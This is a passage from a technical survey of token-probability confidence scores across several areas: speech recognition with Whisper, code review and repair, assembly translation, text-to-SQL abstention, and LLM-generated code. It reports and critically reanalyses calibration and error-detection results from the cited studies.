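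Whisper also estimates the probability that a window contains no speech, and skips the window if this is above 0.6 and the log-probability check has failed. A window that is probably silent therefore still gets a transcript if the text passes the log-probability check. A later code change, OpenAI's *Bugfix*, keeps this requirement, so repetitive text alone does not make Whisper treat a window as silent.

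The Whisper paper added these features one at a time and measured the average WER on seven sets of long recordings. Beam search lowered it from 11.0% to 10.6%. Adding the retries next left all seven results the same to the last reported digit, and the silence rule then lowered the average to 10.2%. Either the retries hardly ever affected these recordings, or the table has a mistake.

### Invented passages

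The silence rule fails when Whisper assigns high confidence to invented text. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to 26,963 clips, mostly of noise and everyday sounds, in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*. At the default thresholds, the rule passed 72.6% of the clips as speech with the small model and 86.9% with the much larger large-v3. Removing clips labelled as speech, music or human sounds from one of the datasets barely changed the rates for that dataset.

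These figures may overstate the problem, because a clip can pass the rule even if the model wrote nothing. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) counts a clip as hallucinated only if the transcript is not empty. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) used a similar definition and found that large-v3 invented text for 40.3% of 301,317 files without speech. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35% of this invented text, probably because many training transcripts came from online videos.

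Barański and colleagues added other sounds before or after 80 short speech recordings and looked for loops and known stock phrases in the transcripts. Widening the beam from 1 to 5 raised the share of files with either problem from 19.5% to 28.2%. Loops stayed at about 15% of files, while stock phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. A stock phrase is likely text whatever the audio contains, much like the copied sentences that wide beams produce in translation.

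*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that lowering the no-speech threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the average hallucination rate only from 47.2% to 46.0%. Under OpenAI's rule, no setting of this threshold can remove an invented passage with a log-probability above −1.

Checks outside the recogniser worked much better. In a further test by Barański and colleagues, unprocessed transcripts had a WER of 104.8%, which is possible because insertions count as errors. Cutting out non-speech sounds beforehand with a separate speech detector reduced it to 8.0%. Removing loops and stock phrases from the transcripts instead reduced it to 17.1%, and doing both reduced it to 6.5%. A phrase list can delete words that someone really said, so Barański and colleagues left common phrases such as "thank you" off theirs.

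### Errors in single words

Whisper's probabilities are more useful for finding wrong words in real speech. *Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) used them to score each word that Whisper large-v3 wrote for seven Russian lectures. Flagging the lowest-scoring 5% of words caught about 35% of the wrong ones, not counting words the model had missed. If about 8% of the written words were wrong, which would fit the overall word error rate of 9.3%, more than half of the flagged words were wrong. Comparing the transcript with a second recogniser's, or with Whisper's own transcript of a slowed-down recording, was not reliably better. With Niehues and Pham's older recogniser, catching a similar share of the wrong words required flagging the lowest-scoring 10%.

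Many words consist of several tokens, so a word score has to combine the tokens' probabilities. Bondarenko and colleagues found that the lowest token log-probability and the sum both worked better than the mean. Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, also got the best results with the lowest token probability. They compared this score with an added module similar to Li and colleagues' and with a copy of Whisper retrained to read the audio and the finished transcript and give each word a confidence score instead of predicting the next token. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating correct from wrong words in Whisper-large transcripts.

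| Test set | WER | Lowest token probability | Added module | Retrained Whisper-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 10.1% | 0.862 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| LibriSpeech, clear | 2.6% | 0.783 | 0.799 | 0.922 |
| LibriSpeech, difficult | 5.3% | 0.809 | 0.849 | 0.920 |
| VoxPopuli | 7.1% | 0.736 | 0.706 | 0.773 |
| CHiME-6 | 25.5% | 0.694 | 0.732 | 0.898 |
| FLEURS | 6.3% | 0.764 | 0.735 | 0.828 |
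| French audiobooks | 8.6% | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.896 |
| Italian audiobooks | 17.7% | 0.728 | 0.705 | 0.851 |
| Portuguese audiobooks | 7.9% | 0.794 | 0.732 | 0.863 |

Aggarwal and colleagues write that the added module consistently beat Whisper's own probabilities, but its AUROC was lower than theirs on five of the nine test sets. The module and the retrained Whisper were both trained on the English part of Common Voice, a multilingual collection of recordings, and the module seems to have fit that data too closely. Li and colleagues' module carried over from audiobooks to newspaper text read aloud, but that is a smaller change. The retrained Whisper performed best on every test set, though it requires running a second large model.

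Background noise makes confident errors more common. Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, mixed 400 recorded sentences with speech-like noise at 29 levels and transcribed them with a medium-sized Whisper model. After removing obvious hallucinations, they found that 5.0% of tokens were wrong despite a probability of at least 0.7 in the mildest noise, compared with 22.4% in the heaviest. Expected calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

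Even in mild noise, a threshold that caught three-quarters of the wrong tokens would also have flagged a quarter of the correct ones. Huo and colleagues trained a small network to find overconfident tokens and lower their probabilities. In heavy noise, this cut the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 but hardly helped separate correct tokens from wrong ones. In moderate noise, where the original probabilities were already well calibrated, it made calibration worse.

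## Models that revise or translate code

There are usually several correct ways to write a program, but a single wrong token can stop it from working. A confidence score for code therefore has to fall when there is a small error, without penalising a model for choosing between good alternatives. Revised code is also difficult to score because most of it repeats the input, so most of its tokens are easy to predict whether or not the change is right.

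### Confidence in code-review suggestions

In a code review, a developer submits code and a colleague asks for improvements before accepting it. Tufano, Pascarella and colleagues (2022) trained a T5 model to do parts of this work in *Using Pre-Trained Models to Boost Code Review Automation*. The model is an encoder-decoder Transformer with about 60 million parameters. They collected 167,799 examples from open-source Java projects, each with a submitted method (a named block of code), a reviewer's comment and the revised method.

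The model learned three tasks: revising a method without seeing the reviewer's comment, revising it to follow the comment, and writing the comment. The test set had about 16,780 examples. The researchers used greedy decoding (a beam width of 1), took the log-likelihood of each output as its confidence, and sorted the outputs into ten bands from 0 to 1. They counted an output as correct only if it was identical to what the developer or reviewer had written.

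| Task | Exact matches, all outputs | Exact matches, confidence above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the code unprompted | 4.48% | 14.24% |
| Revise the code to follow a comment | 14.08% | 28.23% |
| Write the comment | 2.12% | 22.23% |

Outputs with higher scores are clearly more likely to match, even when compared across inputs. Outputs in the top band matched twice as often as outputs overall when the model was following a comment, three times as often when it was revising unprompted and ten times as often when it was writing a comment. But the score is far from calibrated as a probability of matching, since between 72% and 86% of outputs scoring above 0.9 did not match.

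The totals also limit the size of the top band. The model wrote 356 comments that matched the reviewer's. The top band, where 22.23% of outputs matched, therefore had at most about 1,600 outputs, or 10% of the test set. The same calculation gives a maximum of 31% for unprompted revision and 50% for following a comment.

Length may explain part of the improvement. Without length normalisation, a method of 100 tokens scores above 0.9 only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above 0.998. Short outputs tend to score higher because fewer token probabilities are multiplied together, and they are also easier to match exactly. Length could matter most for comments, which range from a few words to several sentences.

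### What exact match misses

In one test example, the reviewer wrote "Inline this variable", meaning the code should use a value directly instead of storing it first. The model did this correctly, but its output still counted as wrong because the developer had also made another change the reviewer had not requested.

To see how common such cases were, three of the researchers inspected the 100 most confident "wrong" outputs for each task:

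| Task | Equivalent to the reference | Different but valid | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the code unprompted | 1 | 10 | 89 |
| Revise the code to follow a comment | 6 | 56 | 38 |
| Write the comment | 36 | 10 | 54 |

Of the 100 mismatches checked for each task, 62 were acceptable when the model followed a comment, 46 when it wrote one and 11 when it revised code unprompted. If these shares held for every mismatch in the top band, about 73% of the band's outputs would be acceptable for following a comment, 58% for writing one and 24% for unprompted revision. These estimates are well below 90%, and they are probably too high because the researchers checked only the most confident mismatches.

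The ranking is also less certain than it appears, because Tufano and colleagues did not inspect low-confidence mismatches, which might be acceptable as often as high-confidence ones. If 62% of all mismatches were acceptable when the model followed a comment, 67% of all outputs would be acceptable, compared with 73% of those in the top band. The score would then be only slightly useful, even though the top band's exact-match rate is twice the average.

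Measuring similarity would not solve the problem. CodeBLEU compares the wording and structure of two programs, and the median score was above 0.80 for both revision tasks. But Tufano and colleagues point out that a model that returned the method unchanged would probably also score high.

### The least certain token in an edit

Averages can hide a single improbable token, especially in revised code. If a model copies 99 tokens with a probability close to 1 and gives the one token that matters a probability of 0.3, the geometric mean is still 0.988.

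*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the lowest token probability with the geometric and arithmetic means of the token probabilities for 14 open language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. The models repaired 777 ordinary bugs and 1,041 security flaws, and revised 900 pieces of code to follow review comments.

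The researchers measured ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 0 for a random ranking and cannot exceed about 0.7 with right-or-wrong labels. The table gives the range across the 14 models. "Some progress" means the revision is closer to the developer's version than the original code was.

| Task | Standard | Lowest token probability | The two averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | Exact match | 0.26 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.39 |
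| Security repair | Some progress | 0.08 to 0.31 | 0.04 to 0.27 |
| Security repair | Static checks | 0.00 to 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The last row uses static analysis, in which a program inspects code without running it. A repair passed if the original warning disappeared and no new ones appeared. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the repairs passed, but only 4% to 12% matched the developer's version exactly. The scores were poor predictors of which repairs would pass. The best τ of 0.18 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.64, while the τ of 0.45 for bug repair corresponds to at least 0.82. A score can therefore be good at predicting whether a model will reproduce a developer's edit but much worse at predicting whether a repair removes the problem.

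For review comments, the averages ranked revisions better than the scores based on the least certain tokens. Lin and colleagues suggest that these comments allow more solutions, so a low token probability often reflects a choice between valid edits. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), which studies newly written code, averages the few highest token entropies because a single high-entropy token may be harmless.

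Lin and colleagues also used Platt scaling to turn the scores into probabilities. For bug repair, the averages often produced nearly the same probability for every revision, while the lowest token probability produced a wide range of values and a calibration error of 0.04 to 0.08. This comparison may underrate the averages, because they are so close together that the fitted curve has to be very steep, and the standard fitting procedure penalises steep curves. Spreading the averages out before fitting would probably help.

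A repair can pass static checks and still break something else, so running the revised code would be a better test. Recent work that runs code to estimate uncertainty mostly concerns new functions rather than revised code. *Code-MUE* (2026), for instance, runs several sampled programs and compares their behaviour, because token probabilities can correlate only weakly with correctness.

### Repairing uncertain tokens

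A system can also use low token probabilities to decide where to attempt a repair. *Guess & Sketch* (Lee, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2023) translates assembly code, the low-level instructions for a processor, between the ARMv8 and RISC-V processor families. An encoder-decoder model with 400 million parameters first writes a translation. The system then marks every token with a probability below 0.9. It also marks references to data stored elsewhere in the program, because the model often gives these a high probability even when they are wrong.

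The system replaces the marked tokens with holes and uses the model's attention weights to find the matching block of the original program. A symbolic solver, which analyzes code mathematically, then searches for values to fill the holes that make the two blocks equivalent. If it finds none, the system keeps the model's version.

Suppose the original block multiplies a number *a* by 10. The model's version adds two shifted copies of *a*, since shifting a binary number left by *n* places multiplies it by 2ⁿ. It shifts the first copy by 3 places, with a probability of 0.98, and the second by 2 places, with a probability of 0.6. The result is 8*a* + 4*a* = 12*a*, which is wrong. The second shift is below the cut-off, so the solver replaces it with an unknown *h* and solves

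$$8a + 2^h a = 10a \quad \text{for every } a$$

The solution is *h* = 1. If the model had assigned the wrong shift a probability of 0.95, the system would not have marked it and the error would have remained.

Lee and colleagues ran the translated programs and compared their results with those of the originals, trying up to 100 candidates for each program. The table shows how many programs were correct with the model alone and with the solver added.

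| Test programs | RISC-V to ARMv8 | ARMv8 to RISC-V |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mathematical problems | 31 → 36 | 30 → 34 |
| 82 further mathematical problems | 28 → 34 | 31 → 42 |
| 16 benchmark programs | 1 → 3 | 1 → 4 |
| 11 Unix commands | 4 → 9 | 9 → 9 |

The total number of correct translations rose from 135 to 171 out of 308, but token probabilities may have contributed little to this gain. On the first 45 problems, counting both directions, failures caused by bad references fell from 11 to 1, while failures in mathematics, logic and memory use rose from 7 to 8. The rule that marks references could therefore account for the whole improvement on these problems.

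The paper's two examples fit this explanation. The solver repaired a bad reference to the stored number 5.0, but it could not repair code in which the model had, with low confidence, chosen the wrong registers (the processor's small storage slots). The system also corrected the same number of programs at cut-offs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, although it took 2.2 times as long at 0.95 as at 0.8.

Low probabilities may still have marked real errors that the solver could not fix, since it handles only short blocks and does not support branches or most memory operations. A system can also have the model make the repair. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair via Faulty Token Localization and Quality-Aware Patch Refinement* (2025) looks for positions where the two most probable tokens have similar probabilities, then generates new versions of the patch from those positions.

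### Ranking patches and deciding whether to use one

Program-repair systems usually generate many patches for each bug. Beam search is the most common way to rank them, according to *A Survey of Learning-based Automated Program Repair* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023). The system then compiles the patches and runs the project's tests on them, often stopping at the first patch that passes.

Ranking candidate patches matters because testing them is slow. Chen, Kommrusch and colleagues (2019), in *SequenceR*, estimated that their system could generate 37,500 candidate patches for 75 bugs in nine minutes, but that running the tests would take about 105 hours. However, Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary beam search considers only probability, so it can rank a patch highly even if it uses a nonexistent variable. Some systems check variable names during the search to avoid this.

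Chen and colleagues tested SequenceR on 75 Java bugs that developers had fixed by replacing one line. They gave the model the location of each bug and used a beam of 50.

| Result | Bugs with at least one such patch | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 58 | 2,321 |
| Compiles | 53 | 761 |
| Passes all tests | 19 | 61 |
| Equivalent to the developer's fix | 14 | 18 |

Only 18 of the 61 patches that passed the tests were equivalent to the developer's fix. Test suites can accept bad patches because they cover only some of a program's behaviour, and exact match can reject good ones, so researchers often add a manual check. In *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025), two authors inspected every patch that passed the tests.

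For 12 of the 14 bugs that SequenceR could fix, the highest-ranked patch that passed the tests was correct. This is encouraging for beam ranking, but the tests had already removed 2,260 of the 2,321 patches, so the result does not show how often the first patch in the original beam was correct.

A patch's rank also does not indicate whether the beam contains a correct patch. The top patch might have a probability of 0.6 for one bug and 0.01 for another, but it ranks first in both beams. SequenceR generated patches for 44 bugs without finding a correct one, and each of those beams still had a top patch. Deciding whether to use a patch requires information that is comparable across bugs, such as a test result or a confidence score with a threshold.

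If SequenceR returned the highest-ranked passing patch for each of the 19 bugs, 12 patches would be correct and seven would be wrong. For two of the seven, a correct patch was further down the beam and could have been returned with a better ranking. For the other five, none of the passing patches was correct, so the system could have avoided an error only by returning no patch.

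## Text-to-SQL: withholding queries that are likely to be wrong

A text-to-SQL system turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. To answer "How many patients were admitted in May?", it has to choose the right table, filter on the right date column and count each patient once. If it gets one of these steps wrong, the query usually still runs and returns a number. A user who can't read SQL has no way to tell that the number is wrong, so a confidence score may be the only warning.

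Text-to-SQL suits tests of confidence scores because a program can run the generated query and a reference query written by a person, then compare the results. Unlike exact match, this comparison accepts correct queries that are written differently from the reference. The resulting labels still contain mistakes, because a wrong query can return the right result by luck and the reference query can be wrong. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, describe a reference query that looks for a student named "timmothy" in a database that stores the name as "Timmothy". The reference query returns nothing, so a generated query that finds the student is marked wrong. Based on an expert audit, they estimate that 17.5% of the 508 questions in their benchmark have a defective reference query.

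### Withholding queries with high token entropy

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested five systems. Two were the encoder-decoder models T5-large and T5-3B. Two were versions of Llama 3 8B, one with all its weights fine-tuned and one trained with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The fifth, DAIL-SQL, gave GPT-4 five solved examples similar to the new question.

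For T5 and Llama, the score was the highest token entropy in the query. GPT-4's full token probabilities were not available, so its score was the mean token log-probability, which makes it hard to compare GPT-4 fairly with the other two. Somov and Tutubalina do not state which decoding method they used. Both scores can be computed just as well with greedy decoding, so the results are evidence about token probabilities rather than beam search in particular.

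There were four tests, each with a different kind of distribution shift:

- **New databases:** no database appears in both the training and test data.
- **New query structures:** the databases are familiar, but the test queries combine SQL elements in new ways.
- **Longer queries:** the model trains on short queries and has to write longer ones.
- **Clinical questions:** the EHRSQL benchmark asks about hospital records and includes questions that the database cannot answer.

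Somov and Tutubalina set the threshold in three ways. The first applied a cut-off directly to the score. The second used logistic regression to estimate the probability of an error and rejected a query if that probability was above 50%. The third used a Gaussian mixture, which models the scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for correct queries and one for wrong ones, and assigned each query to the more likely curve.

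They fitted each threshold on half of the test set and tested it on the other half, so the thresholds were tuned on the new kind of data even though the model had not trained on it. A threshold fitted on the old data could do worse.

On average, the mixture caught 80% of the errors and the other two methods caught 87%, but all three rejected many correct queries. Logistic regression rejected every correct query from both Llama models in every test. This is odd, because at least 64% of those models' queries were correct in three of the four tests, and a rule that rejects only probable errors should have accepted most of them. The fitting may have given errors extra weight or gone wrong in some other way.

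### Two definitions of the false discovery rate

The paper defines its false discovery rate in two ways, so it is hard to tell how many correct queries were rejected. The text defines the rate as 1 minus precision, which is the share of rejected queries that were correct. The table captions describe it as the ratio of correct queries that were wrongly rejected. The paper then subtracts the rate from accuracy in its tables, which makes sense only if the rate is a share of all queries.

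When a method rejects every query, the tables give a rate equal to the system's accuracy instead of 100%, so the rate can't be a share of the correct queries alone. The table below gives the results for T5-3B with the Gaussian mixture and treats the rate as a share of all queries, as the subtraction requires. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Test | Accuracy before withholding | Errors caught | Correct but withheld | Correct and accepted | Errors among accepted |
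|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New databases | 70.9% | 81.6% | 44.4% | 26.5% | 17% |
| New query structures | 73.8% | 60.8% | 33.5% | 40.4% | 20% |
| Longer queries | 28.2% | 85.2% | 17.0% | 11.2% | 49% |
| Clinical questions | 71.2% | 91.9% | 8.6% | 62.6% | 4% |

On the clinical questions, withholding cut the share of wrong answers from 29% to 4% and kept most of the correct ones. On new databases, it withheld more than 60% of the correct queries and still left 17% errors. If the rate is 1 minus precision, the correct queries withheld would be 19% of all queries on new databases instead of 44%, and 2.5% on clinical questions instead of 8.6%. The clinical result would be much better than the others under either interpretation.

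More accurate systems did not always benefit more. GPT-4 was right on 86% of the questions that needed new query structures, but rejecting its low-scoring queries with the mixture left only 1.4% of all questions with a correct answer. A two-part mixture always divides the scores into two groups, even when few queries are wrong.

### Calibration and query complexity

Somov and Tutubalina also measured how much recalibration improved the scores. They rescaled the raw scores to run from 0 to 1, then compared them with the scores from isotonic regression and Platt scaling. For T5-3B, isotonic regression lowered the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.106, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.108. The last column below, calculated from the accuracies, gives the Brier score if every query in a test were given a score equal to the system's accuracy on that test.

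| System | Stretched scores | Isotonic regression | Same value for every query |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.20 | 0.117 | 0.21 |
| T5-3B | 0.17 | 0.106 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 (DAIL-SQL) | 0.239 | 0.152 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3, all weights | 0.21 | 0.175 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3, LoRA | 0.22 | 0.199 | 0.22 |

The T5 scores were clearly informative once recalibrated. The scores from the LoRA version of Llama were only slightly better than a constant score, so no threshold on them could have worked well.

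Somov and Tutubalina expected the T5 models to be less confident in wrong queries that were long or used many tables and columns, but they found no clear relationship between confidence and either property. A complicated wrong query was about as likely to get past the threshold as a simple one.

### ProbGate

On the clinical questions, most systems were better at catching unanswerable questions than at catching wrong queries for answerable ones. Unanswerable questions were central to a 2024 contest built on the same benchmark. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) describes the goal as building systems that abstain both when a question is unanswerable and when their query is likely to be wrong.

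A system earned 1 point for a correct answer or for abstaining on an unanswerable question, and nothing for abstaining on an answerable one. In the main ranking, every other outcome cost 10 points. If a question is answerable and the query has a chance *p* of being correct, answering pays only when

$$p - 10(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{10}{11} \approx 0.91$$

Kim, Han and Kim (2024) describe their third-placed system in *ProbGate at EHRSQL 2024*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 4,674 answerable questions. To score a query, they averaged the ten lowest log-probabilities among its tokens, excluding SQL keywords such as SELECT because they expected more errors in table and column names. They withheld the 425 lowest-scoring queries out of 1,167, then ran the rest and withheld any that produced a database error.

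This raised the score from −191 to 74 out of 100. Abstaining on every question would have scored 20. The published scores imply that mistakes fell from 309 to 9, that the system withheld about 130 of its 858 correct answers, and that running the queries removed at most ten beyond the 425. On the development data, a GPT-3.5 classifier trained to recognise unanswerable questions resulted in mistakes on 6.0% of questions, compared with 0.9% for ProbGate.

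The threshold is unlikely to carry over to other data. Kim and colleagues chose it partly from scores on the test set, and they warn that the settings are sensitive to the dataset. Withholding exactly 425 queries works only if all the questions are available at once and the share of bad queries is known.

Before fine-tuning, the log-probabilities for answerable and unanswerable questions largely overlapped. Fine-tuning on answerable questions alone made the model more confident on those and separated the two groups. A general-purpose model that has not been trained on the database may therefore give a much weaker signal.

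### Unanswerable questions that are easy to spot

Many of the unanswerable questions in EHRSQL can be recognised without looking at a query or a confidence score. *Towards Unbiased Evaluation of Detecting Unanswerable Questions in EHRSQL* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word "phone" appeared in 21 unanswerable questions and no answerable ones in the validation data.

One test used the length-normalised log-probability of the top query from a T5-base model with an ordinary beam search of width 5. The threshold was set so that at least 99% of the accepted queries in the validation data were correct. On the test set, it let through correct answers to 12.5% of the answerable questions, compared with 3.3% for a threshold on maximum token entropy. Neither threshold let through any mistakes.

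Adding a filter for suspicious words and phrases to the beam score raised the 12.5% figure to 90.7%, although the share of accepted queries that were correct fell to 95.8%. This is probably because a few unanswerable questions had high scores and forced the threshold up. Once the filter had removed them, the threshold could be much lower.

Yang and colleagues then rearranged the data so that the test set contained most of the questions with telltale words and the validation data only a few. The filter raised the beam score's result only from 43.2% to 45.5%, and maximum entropy did about as well as the beam score, at 42.6%. With the larger T5-large model, the beam score let through correct answers to only 8.2% of answerable questions. When a target is as strict as 99%, a few mistakes with high confidence scores can determine the threshold, so small differences between the scores' results mean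 little.

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward et al., 2026) found the same weakness in the benchmark. Mean token entropy detected unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.947, but a simple classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.955. Mean token entropy was close to chance at separating GPT-4o-mini's correct answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.565. A confidence score can therefore do well overall on EHRSQL while barely detecting wrong queries. *SCARE* (2025), a newer clinical benchmark, adds harder unanswerable questions about columns that are plausible in hospital records but missing from the database.

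### Rescaling the probability of the whole query

*Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) compared four ways to combine token probabilities on the Spider benchmark and the more difficult BIRD. An OpenAI model wrote the queries, and other models assigned a probability to each token. The table gives the AUROC with probabilities from Llama 3.1 70B.

| Score | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
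| Product of all tokens | 0.797 | 0.747 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.655 | 0.655 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.603 | 0.708 |
| Geometric mean | 0.580 | 0.692 |

The product also performed best with each of the other three scoring models. This fits the idea that the product suits outputs in which every part must be right. The product may also do well because harder questions tend to need longer queries, which get lower products. Ramachandran and Sarawagi do not report how well query length alone predicts errors.

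The raw product greatly underestimated the probability that a query was correct. On Spider, where 78% of the queries were correct, its calibration error was 0.68, and recalibration reduced this to about 0.12. The raw arithmetic mean had an error of only 0.05 on Spider but 0.45 on BIRD. It probably gave high values on both benchmarks, which happened to be close to the accuracy on Spider but not to the 43% accuracy on BIRD.

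Ramachandran and Sarawagi also recalibrated on one set of databases and tested the result on another. The table shows the outcome of accepting queries with a recalibrated product of at least 0.9.

| Benchmark | Labelled examples from | Accepted queries that are correct | Correct queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Same database | 86.1% | 57.3% |
| Spider | Other databases | 90.4% | 41.0% |
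| BIRD | Same database | 65.1% | 8.7% |
| BIRD | Other databases | 72.8% | 2.8% |

With examples from other databases, the system accepted fewer correct queries, but those it accepted were slightly more often correct. On Spider, the gap in accepted queries disappeared at a cut-off of 0.8, so the gap matters most at strict thresholds. On BIRD, neither version came close to the 90% accuracy that a score of 0.9 should indicate.

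The averages also hide large differences between databases. With recalibration on other databases, the share of accepted Spider queries that were correct ranged from 73% to 100% across databases. A company that uses one cut-off for all its databases could find almost no errors among the accepted queries in one database and errors in about a quarter of them in another. Checking some labelled queries from each database would reveal this.

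### Checking the query with another model

Token probabilities predict errors less well when the questions are difficult. Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, sampled eight queries from GPT-4o-mini for each of 800 BIRD questions and scored the most common one, which was correct for only 45% of the questions. Mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.669, about the same as counting how many of the eight samples were identical (0.675). The difference was not significant, although *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey, describes token-probability scores as generally better than scores based on repeated sampling. Checking whether the query ran and returned any rows predicted correctness no better than chance.

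Language models that read the question and judged the query did better. GPT-4o reached an AUROC of 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.776. Combining them raised the AUROC to 0.822 because they made different mistakes. The judges can assess whether a query computes the right quantity, while the log-probability reflects only how likely the model that generated the query was to write it. Most difficulties in these tests came from calculations, such as ratios and percentages, rather than from choosing the wrong table.

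Smaller models that Richardson trained as judges scored 0.77 to 0.80 on familiar databases but only 0.66 to 0.67 on new ones, about the same as log-probability. GPT-4o, without training for the task, scored 0.71 on the same comparison. An inexpensive trained judge could therefore suit a company with a fixed set of databases, but like a fitted threshold, it does worse under distribution shift.

Song and colleagues trained classifiers that took all the steps of a text-to-SQL agent as input, including its queries and their results, and used Chow's rule to decide which answers to withhold. When the penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a correct one, the threshold was 0.5. At that threshold, 69% of GPT-4o's answers were correct, up from 54%, but it answered 55% of questions, down from 84%. When the penalty was nine times the reward, the threshold was 0.9, and only three of 2,101 test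 questions had an answer above it. Withholding almost everything was the right choice under that penalty, but it did not make a useful product.

A formal guarantee still depends on good labels. Liu and colleagues used conformal risk control to set a threshold meant to keep wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. By the benchmark's own labels, two models met this target, with error rates of 9.9% and 9.8%. When two SQL experts judged the answers, the rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. A stricter automatic test, which compares query results on many versions of each database, put the rates at 13.0% and 20.3%, lower than the experts' rate for the first model and higher for the second.

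## Large language models: generated code and the effect of preference tuning

General-purpose language models can do most of the tasks in the earlier sections, including translation, code repair and text-to-SQL. They first learn to predict the next token in a large collection of text. Most then go through supervised fine-tuning, where they learn to imitate example answers, and preference tuning, where they learn from judgements of which answers are better. Preference tuning could make token probabilities a worse guide to errors, because it rewards answers that people like, while the first two stages reward a model for giving high probability to its training text.

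### Predicting whether generated code works

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, tested confidence scores on three older models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2. The models completed a missing line in each of 1,988 functions from real Python projects, wrote short functions from descriptions, and repaired single-line bugs. The researchers used greedy decoding. In most of the experiments, code counted as correct if it passed all the available tests for that project or problem.

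Two of the scores were the product and the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities. For the other two, the researchers showed the model its own code. One score was the probability the model gave to the answer "True" when asked whether the code was correct, and the other was the model's confidence, which it was asked to state as a number.

To judge the scores, they compared each Brier score with that of a constant guess equal to the share of correct outputs:

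$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{\text{Brier score of the constant guess}}$$

A perfect score has a skill of 1, the constant guess has a skill of 0, and anything worse than that has negative skill. The table gives GPT-3.5's results on line completion and on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, with skill shown before and after Platt scaling.

| Score | Completion, AUROC | Completion, skill | HumanEval, AUROC | HumanEval, skill |
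|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.67 | −0.03 → 0.07 | 0.77 | −1.70 → 0.15 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.68 | −0.87 → 0.08 | 0.61 | −0.18 → −0.02 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.54 | −0.13 → 0.00 | 0.73 | −0.47 → 0.12 |
| Stated confidence | 0.53 | −0.92 → 0.00 | 0.54 | −0.24 → −0.05 |

Before rescaling, none of these scores beat the constant guess. On HumanEval, 65% of the programs were correct and the product of the token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.63, so the product must have been close to zero for nearly all the programs. On line completion, the mean token probability was far too high. Only 52% of the lines with a mean above 0.9 passed the tests, though that is still well above the pass rate of about a third for all lines.

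After rescaling, the product did best on HumanEval, as it did for SQL queries. In both tasks, every part of the output must be right. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.64 on HumanEval, so it may explain some of the product's advantage over the mean. Both token scores were weak on 120 bugs in Java programs, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57. The probability of "True" had an AUROC of 0.67, but GPT-3.5 fixed only 23 of the bugs, too few for a firm comparison.

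The scores were much better at predicting whether a completed line would match the original exactly than whether it would pass the tests. For GPT-3.5, the rescaled product had a skill of 0.38 for exact matches and 0.07 for passing the tests. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap in repairs to security flaws. About half of the completed lines that passed the tests differed from the original. The underlying problem is that programs that behave identically share the probability between them, as equally good translations do. Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026) call this "program aliasing" in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*.

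Across all the tests, Platt scaling cut the average calibration error from 0.32 to 0.03. Part of this improvement is illusory, because Platt scaling fits a nearly constant curve to an uninformative score, and that is enough to bring the calibration error close to zero. Rescaling could also take more than 64 labelled examples to help at all.

A fitted curve did not always work on other tasks. When Spiess and colleagues fitted the probability of "True" on one set of function-writing problems and applied the curve to another, the average skill fell only from 0.14 to 0.12. When they fitted the product on line completion and applied the curve to whole functions, the average skill fell from 0.12 to −1.28. A whole function has many more tokens than a line, so a product that is unusually low for a line can be normal for a function.

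Virk, Devanbu and Ahmed (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in LLM-Generated Code Summaries with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, found similar miscalibration in short summaries of code. They counted a summary as correct if it was similar enough to the developer's own, which was true of 13% to 26% of the summaries, depending on the model and programming language. The geometric mean of the token probabilities was much too high, with calibration errors of 0.31 to 0.68. Platt scaling reduced the errors to between 0.01 and 0.03, with skill of 0.03 to 0.11.

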